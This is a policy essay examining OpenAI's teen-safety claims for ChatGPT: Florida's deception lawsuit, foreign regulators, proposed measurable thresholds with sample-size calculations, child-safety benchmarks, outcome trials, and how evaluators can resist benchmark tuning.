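OpenAI would argue for the first meaning and stress the word "helps". A seat belt helps keep passengers safe even though some still die in crashes. On that reading, the sentence is true. OpenAI could point to the limits on sensitive content and the default to the teenage version when it was unsure of someone's age.

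Florida's best argument rests on the words "by default". They suggest that children are protected even if their parents do nothing, which was untrue for any teenager OpenAI had mistaken for an adult. If the company knew when it published the sentence that the error rate was close to the 12% reported in March, it left out a fact many parents would have wanted.

The third meaning is harder to get from the sentence, which does not mention alerts. The fourth depends on what a parent understands by "safe". OpenAI's later under-18 scores cannot settle it because they come from deliberately difficult cases.

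Based on the public evidence, the sentence is incomplete but not plainly false. A court might still find it deceptive, because it would consider the overall impression the advertisement gave as well as the accuracy of each word. A more accurate version would be less attractive as advertising but would give parents information they could act on: "ChatGPT limits some content on accounts we identify as belonging to teens. Link your account to receive alerts, which may miss emergencies."

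### Better evidence or vaguer promises?

Florida's lawyers open their complaint by quoting another of OpenAI's lines, "Built with safety in mind", and respond, "Not so." *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's line. It is much harder to disprove than the one about defaults because it describes what OpenAI was thinking about, and nearly every company thinks about safety to some extent. Courts often treat such general praise as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact.

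Lawsuits risk pushing OpenAI towards statements that parents can't check. Parents could check a statement that OpenAI aims to alert them within an hour, but not a statement that it cares about families, so only the first is likely to lead to a penalty. The risk of penalties could also discourage OpenAI from publishing test results.

Being vague about safety could still increase OpenAI's liability for what it leaves out, because Florida also accuses the company of failing to warn parents about risks. Under a long-standing FTC policy, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and Florida's courts must give the FTC's interpretations great weight. OpenAI would therefore be unwise to call ChatGPT safe for teenagers without testing it first.

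Florida can seek its $10,000 penalties if a company knew "or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. So a company that avoided measuring how often its alerts fail could still lose, because a judge might decide it should have found out.

Publishing accurate failure rates can even be a defence, because a parent who has read that alerts miss one emergency in five is hard to deceive about their reliability. But this works only if OpenAI puts the figure where parents will see it. A low score in a long technical document would not correct an advertisement that presents the alerts as reliable, and it might help the state prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness.

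Liability for deception probably leads companies to make fewer specific claims, but with better evidence behind them. That is a bad tradeoff for families if no other law applies, because the easiest way to correct a misleading claim is to delete it. Such liability works better alongside duties that apply regardless of what a company advertises, such as the risk assessments and audits that Adam's Law will require.

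Courts and attorneys general could also reduce the harm by reserving the largest penalties for confident claims that a company's own data contradicted, with smaller penalties where the company had published its failure rates prominently. A settlement could go further and require OpenAI to publish specified measurements, as Meta's settlement requires an independent auditor. Either approach would make it less risky for OpenAI to publish detailed, unflattering data than to make confident claims about safety.

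### Regulators in Italy, Australia and Britain

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made a specific demand about children long before the American states did. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and the Garante then asked it to add an age gate before restoring access and to provide a plan for stronger age verification. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding a page on which users confirmed their age.

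The age gate relied on self-declaration, so a child could pass it with a false answer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for several failings, including inadequate age checks. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the fine resolved less than the original order suspending the service, which had led to a visible change to the product in four weeks.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry-wide codes in September 2025 that cover AI chatbots and took effect on 9 March 2026. Chatbots that can produce sexual material, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep that material from children. Companies face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the regulator sent its first formal demands for information about chatbots to four companion services, not to OpenAI.

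Under the Australian codes, a regulator can act without first finding a misleading advertisement. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty by promising less, as it could under deception law. The codes are mainly about harmful material, though, so they deal less directly with a polite reply that fails to refer a suicidal teenager to help.

Britain's Online Safety Act was not written for chatbots. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites or lets users share its output with one another. An assistant that only talks to one user could fall outside it. Ofcom has used its powers in response to the sexualised images that Grok made on X, where users could share them. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Those duties would help with child abuse images, but they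 would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a lonely 14-year-old to depend on it, because that content is not illegal.

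## What evidence would show that the commitments are met

To find out how many teenagers OpenAI's protections reach, someone has to turn each commitment into a claim that evidence could disprove, and decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. A court doesn't have to do this, because it can decide whether OpenAI misled parents without knowing that number.

### Five commitments as testable claims

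The thresholds in this table are proposals, and OpenAI has not agreed to any of them. "Clearly" means that the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) is on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Commitment | Measure | Denominator | Threshold | Who holds the data | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors are identified | Share still in the adult version after 14 days | All minors with an account, whatever birth date they gave | At most 1% of 13-year-olds, 2% at 14–15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17 | OpenAI, or a survey panel of families | Clearly above the limit at any age |
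| Crises get a referral | Share of disclosures answered with a hotline, a professional or a medical resource | Disclosures that clinicians judged in advance to need one | 95% for each severe harm | Testers for staged cases, OpenAI for real ones | Clearly below 95% for any severe harm |
| Parents are alerted | Share of cases in which a parent hears within an hour | Linked teenagers in serious danger, including those the software missed | 90% | OpenAI, though testers can check staged cases | Clearly below 90% |
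| The assistant does not foster dependence | Change in emotional dependence and in time spent with friends | All teenagers given the assistant, compared with a similar group without it | No worsening of more than 0.1 standard deviations in six months | Teenagers, through surveys, and OpenAI for hours of use | Clearly worse than that |
| Teenagers benefit | Scores on a test taken without AI | All students offered the assistant, including those who ignore it | A gain of 0.1 standard deviations after a school term | Schools | Clearly less than that |

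The age limits come from New York's proposed rules for social media, and the referral threshold comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute. The threshold for alerts is lower because a person has to review each case and a false alarm can harm a teenager. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is a small gain for one student but worthwhile across millions.

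A company can make a result look good by choosing a narrow denominator. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers alert a parent in 98% of the cases they confirm, but the software flags only half of the teenagers in danger for review. OpenAI could truthfully report 98%, although only 49% of the parents who needed an alert got one.

Outsiders could check age prediction without reading any chats. A polling firm could recruit teenagers who already use ChatGPT, with their parents' consent, and ask them to show which version their account has. If 149 randomly chosen 14- and 15-year-olds all had the teenage version, that would be evidence that age prediction misses at most 2% of users those ages. The check would be easier if OpenAI showed families whether the protections are active, as the Youth AI Safety Institute recommends.

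Dependence is the hardest of the five to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some researchers adapt scales for behavioural addiction, which may not distinguish emotional from functional dependence. A student who can't finish chemistry homework without ChatGPT is functionally dependent on it. OpenAI's rule is about emotional dependence, such as when a student turns to ChatGPT every evening instead of to friends, so a good study would also measure time spent with friends.

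### How many tests a 95% claim needs

Testers could stage disclosures of suicidal thoughts and count how many get a referral. If ChatGPT's true referral rate were exactly 95%, the chance that 59 independent disclosures would all get one would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A perfect result on 59 disclosures therefore supports a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, and 59 is the smallest number for which this holds.

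If the system misses one of 59 disclosures, the result is weak support for the claim, because a system with a true rate of 95% would do at least that well about 20% of the time. To allow for one miss, the testers would need 93 disclosures. The last column of the table shows how often a good system, with a true rate of 98%, would pass each test.

| Misses allowed | Disclosures needed | Chance that a system with a 98% rate passes |
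|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

Small tests are therefore more likely to fail good products, so a developer confident in its safeguard should want a large one. The testers also have to set the number of disclosures in advance. If they planned 59, saw one miss and then added 34 more, they would give the system a second chance to pass, and the risk of wrongly passing a system with a 95% rate would rise from about 5% to 7.5%.

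In a test of 59 disclosures, seven or more misses would show that the true rate is below 95%, while one to six would not settle whether it is. Each severe harm also needs its own test, so testing five harms would take at least 295 disclosures, and the results would apply only to the language and country tested.

The calculation assumes that the disclosures are independent, but those sent from one account share its memory, and a fault such as an inactive parental link would affect every alert from that account. Suppose testers send 20 disclosures from each of 10 accounts, and results on the same account have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 disclosures are then equivalent to about 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 42, independent ones, which is too few to support the claim even if ChatGPT catches all 200.

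Parental alerts are best tested account by account. To support a 90% alert rate, testers would need 29 separate teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account long enough for alerts to work, and all 29 would have to trigger an alert.

### Benchmarks for minors

OpenAI's system-card scores can show whether a new model handles difficult cases better than the last one, but outsiders can't repeat the tests. Public benchmarks solve this problem, because anyone can run the same prompts on any model.

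Early benchmarks for minors mostly tested single prompts. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately for children aged 7 to 12 and for adolescents, but according to a later benchmark, *CAREBench* (2026), its 200 prompts came from existing collections centred on adults. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 models and found that the more interactive ones tended to be less age-appropriate (correlation −0.48). This is weak support for the worry about ChatGPT's warm manner, since the models differed in many other ways.

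Studies find more consistently that models respond better when the prompt indicates that the user is young. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on questions typical of 7- to 11-year-olds. Hints that the speaker was a child raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports an average gain of 26 points on the KORA benchmark when testers gave the model the child's age. A teenager whom age prediction fails to identify as a minor may not get this improvement.

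KORA also shows why an overall safety score cannot replace a test of dependence. How often a model suggested involving a trusted adult explained 77% of the variation in overall scores, while how well it avoided acting like a human companion explained only 1%. A model could therefore rank near the top while still presenting itself as a teenager's friend.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting or refusing an offer of help. A second AI model graded the chatbots on 22 safety criteria.

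The researchers ran the conversations with and without a prompt that gave the user's age range and summarised OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The results are therefore some evidence of what those rules achieve when a model gets them as instructions:

| Failure rate across the 18 chatbots | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
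| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt changed the chatbots' manner far more than their ability to recognise danger. Even on emotional dependence, many replies improved only from a fail to a partial pass. The overall rates also make the chatbots look worse than they would in a typical conversation, because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it overall.

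When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss this increase.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots record before they answer. When this reasoning identified a risk but its plan left out at least one step the criterion required, 58% of replies failed, compared with 14% when the plan included every step. The cases with full plans may have been easier, but the result fits other evidence that assistants often recognise a teenager's distress without naming a source of help.

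These numbers do not measure ChatGPT's failure rates. The researchers tested models through programming interfaces, without ChatGPT's own classifiers or parental alerts. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded real. All 32,555 conversations came from the same 106 scenarios, so they are much less informative than the same number of independent cases would be.

Automated grading adds its own errors. The grading model agreed with most clinicians in 91% of 612 comparisons, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of the reply was only moderate, at 0.66 where 1 is perfect, based on 58 cases. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good replies, even a perfect assistant will score 95%. Clinicians would need to check the failures, and a sample of the passes, before anyone used such a test to enforce a 95% threshold.

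KORA has begun testing real apps with their filters and default settings, which is closer to what a child encounters. It holds four conversations per risk with each app. Passing all four would show, with 95% confidence, only that the app's pass rate is at least about 47%, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. The test can therefore reveal common failures but can't rule out rare ones. The Chinese benchmark *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) warns that its scores do not establish that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised. The same warning applies to the other benchmarks.

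### Logs, incident reports and audits

Only production logs can show how often the safeguards work in ordinary use, because the logs record what teenagers actually write. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), whose primary author works at OpenAI, used large-scale ChatGPT data to study emotional use over time while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI could use similar methods to publish crisis referral rates for teenagers.

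A developer cannot tell from the logs alone which crises the software missed. Suppose teenagers have a million conversations in a week, 1,000 of them involve a crisis, and the software flags 10,000, including 900 of the real crises. The other 100 are among the 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about one. Clinicians would do better to sample heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold and lightly from the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Even then, the logs do not record what happened after the teenager closed the app.

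Incident reports and lawsuits about a single death or missed alert can often reveal how a failure came about, but not how common it is, so they are most useful as a source of new test cases. Crisis helplines could also supply test cases. Crisis Text Line, which has supported more than 12 million crisis conversations in the United States since 2013, is helping the Youth AI Safety Institute write its standards. Common Sense Media's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* explains that distress can emerge indirectly and build across a conversation. Test prompts based on the helpline's experience would answer the criticism that adults invent the tests.

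An independent auditor can check whether a company's published figures match its records, and whether the company changed a threshold shortly before a test. But the auditor cannot determine whether those figures are good enough without a standard to judge them against, and Adam's Law does not set one.

### Studies of real outcomes

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned teenagers to a general-purpose assistant's safety features and measured whether they were better off. The closest studies are about learning. In a trial by Google DeepMind (2026) with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone, eight weeks with Gemini's Guided Learning raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This is good evidence for supervised lessons, but weak evidence about teenagers who use a chatbot alone at night.

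OpenAI's evidence for Study Mode is more mixed than the "promising gains" it cited when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with more than 300 college students. Those offered Study Mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students using ordinary online resources, but in neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. To OpenAI's credit, the trial counted everyone offered the tool, including those who barely used it. But results from college students may not apply to teenagers, who can press "Show me the answer" when an assignment is due.

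That option matters because the effect of AI depends on how students use it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 causal studies for Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). They found that AI helps more when students use it to understand material than when it produces the work for them, though neither use consistently improves learning. They found little evidence on how routine use for learning affects students socially or emotionally, and no conclusive evidence on whether gains last. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school students and another that lowered college students' grades.

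The largest relevant trial is under way in Estonia. All 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in the pilot grades, have access to a learning app based on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical, the University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests. Results were due in late 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated an account. Just under half of them used it weekly, which is fewer than one in five of all students in the pilot grades. If the app raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations among weekly users only, the average gain across everyone offered it would be below 0.04 standard deviations.

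Most experiments on wellbeing have involved adults, and their results disagree. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different voices and kinds of conversation for four weeks, and found no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness or dependence. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may increase loneliness. The larger study could detect smaller effects, and the two studies tested different things. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cautions that findings from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents.

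Studies of adolescents themselves are few:

- In *I am here for you* (2025), 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 compared a chatbot that talked like a friend with one that was open about being a machine. The friendly style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. They only read transcripts, so the study shows what attracts them and not what prolonged use does.
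- *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

The Chinese result suggests that part of the link between chatbots and distress arises because distressed teenagers seek out chatbots, but it does not prove that chatbots are safe. Losing participants can also distort studies of this kind. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), heavier companionship use predicted lower wellbeing among Character.AI users, but only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later. The study adjusted for this statistically but had no follow-up data on the others.

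### A staggered rollout

OpenAI could learn much more by choosing at random which teenagers get a new safeguard first. Suppose it develops a less human-like manner for ChatGPT and is unsure whether this reduces dependence or simply annoys people. The trial could run as follows:

1. Researchers register the outcomes and the analysis in advance.
2. They divide schools into three groups at random. Whole schools are better than individuals, because friends talk and share habits.
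3. Students in the first group get the new manner in January, the second in April and the third in July. Everyone keeps all the existing protections throughout.
4. At each stage, researchers compare students who have the new manner with those still waiting, using surveys and, with permission, records of use.

All the groups get the same model updates and sit exams at the same time, so neither the updates nor the exams could explain a difference between the groups. Surveys are essential because a student who spends less time on ChatGPT may have moved to another chatbot.

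Trials of this size are realistic. *Study protocol of the e-Intervention Enhancing Mental Health in Adolescents (IMPROVA) project* describes a wellbeing programme, without a chatbot, whose organisers planned to enrol 6,000 students in 64 schools, with some schools starting later. If differences between schools accounted for 2% of the variation in wellbeing, a two-group trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting a fall in a rare harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 teenagers in each group, which is practical only with a developer's cooperation.

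The ethical limits on these experiments are strict. Researchers should not withhold a crisis referral or a working parental alert to measure the harm. They could compare two good versions of a feature, such as a hotline number and a button that connects directly to the hotline. When a company has to release a feature gradually anyway, it is also fair to choose at random who gets it first. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so it could have chosen the order at random and learned something with almost no burden on anyone.

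Consent is a harder problem because surveys of minors normally need agreement from both the teenager and a parent, which will exclude many teenagers who hide their chatbot use or fear their parents. Researchers may also avoid the most important questions. *Brief Web-Based Psychological Intervention for Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese Adolescents*, a trial in schools, left the item on suicide and self-harm out of its screening questionnaire because the item was too sensitive. A chatbot trial that asks about suicide needs clinicians ready to respond to the answers and an outside board that can stop the trial early.

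### Access to the data

Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data, arguing that only they can now see when children show distress or how children come to rely on AI. She calls sharing the data a policy choice, not a technical issue, but anonymising it is also a technical problem. Removing names from a teenager's chats is easy, but mentions of a school, a team and a parent's illness may together still identify the writer. OpenAI does not give transcripts to parents, so it would be odd to give them to outsiders.

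A secure research service would avoid most of this. Approved researchers would submit their analysis, and OpenAI would run it on its own systems and release only totals, leaving out small groups. An auditor would check that OpenAI had run the analysis on the full data. Researchers would read conversations only with consent, or in a supervised setting when clinicians need to find missed crises.

OpenAI already has much of the technology needed to measure emotional dependence. For its research on learning, it built classifiers that label moments in de-identified conversations and graders that follow the same learner over time. Adapting these tools would take work, but OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "measure and publish what we are learning" about teenagers, and dependence is one of the main things parents want to know about.

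### Tuning to the test

Developers can train or adjust a product until it passes a published test. KORA describes app makers who changed their instructions to the model and then reran KORA's public benchmark. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the second score is no longer good evidence of how the product behaves in unfamiliar situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that a company can raise its benchmark score without eliminating the underlying harms.

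Assessors can make it harder for developers to tune a product to the test by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them after each round. If a product scored 96% on the public prompts and 80% on equally difficult secret ones, its developer had probably tuned it to the public ones. Outsiders cannot check whether the prompts are fair while they are secret, but they could if assessors published each set after retiring it.

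### Who pays the assessor

Most evaluators of these products depend on the companies in some way. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes industry money, Google DeepMind ran its own trial in Sierra Leone with a partner, and OpenAI is a partner in the Estonian trial. AI Leap, the Estonian programme, has published an independent analysis of its risks by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, but the university also runs the trial.

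An assessment funded by a developer can still be accurate, and researchers who refused all cooperation would have no access to the developer's logs. The source of funding matters less than whether the developer chose the assessor, whether it can delay or block publication, and whether the assessor's next contract depends on a favourable result. A regulator could remove most of these pressures by funding assessments through a fee on every large developer, assigning the assessors itself and requiring them to publish their results whatever they find.
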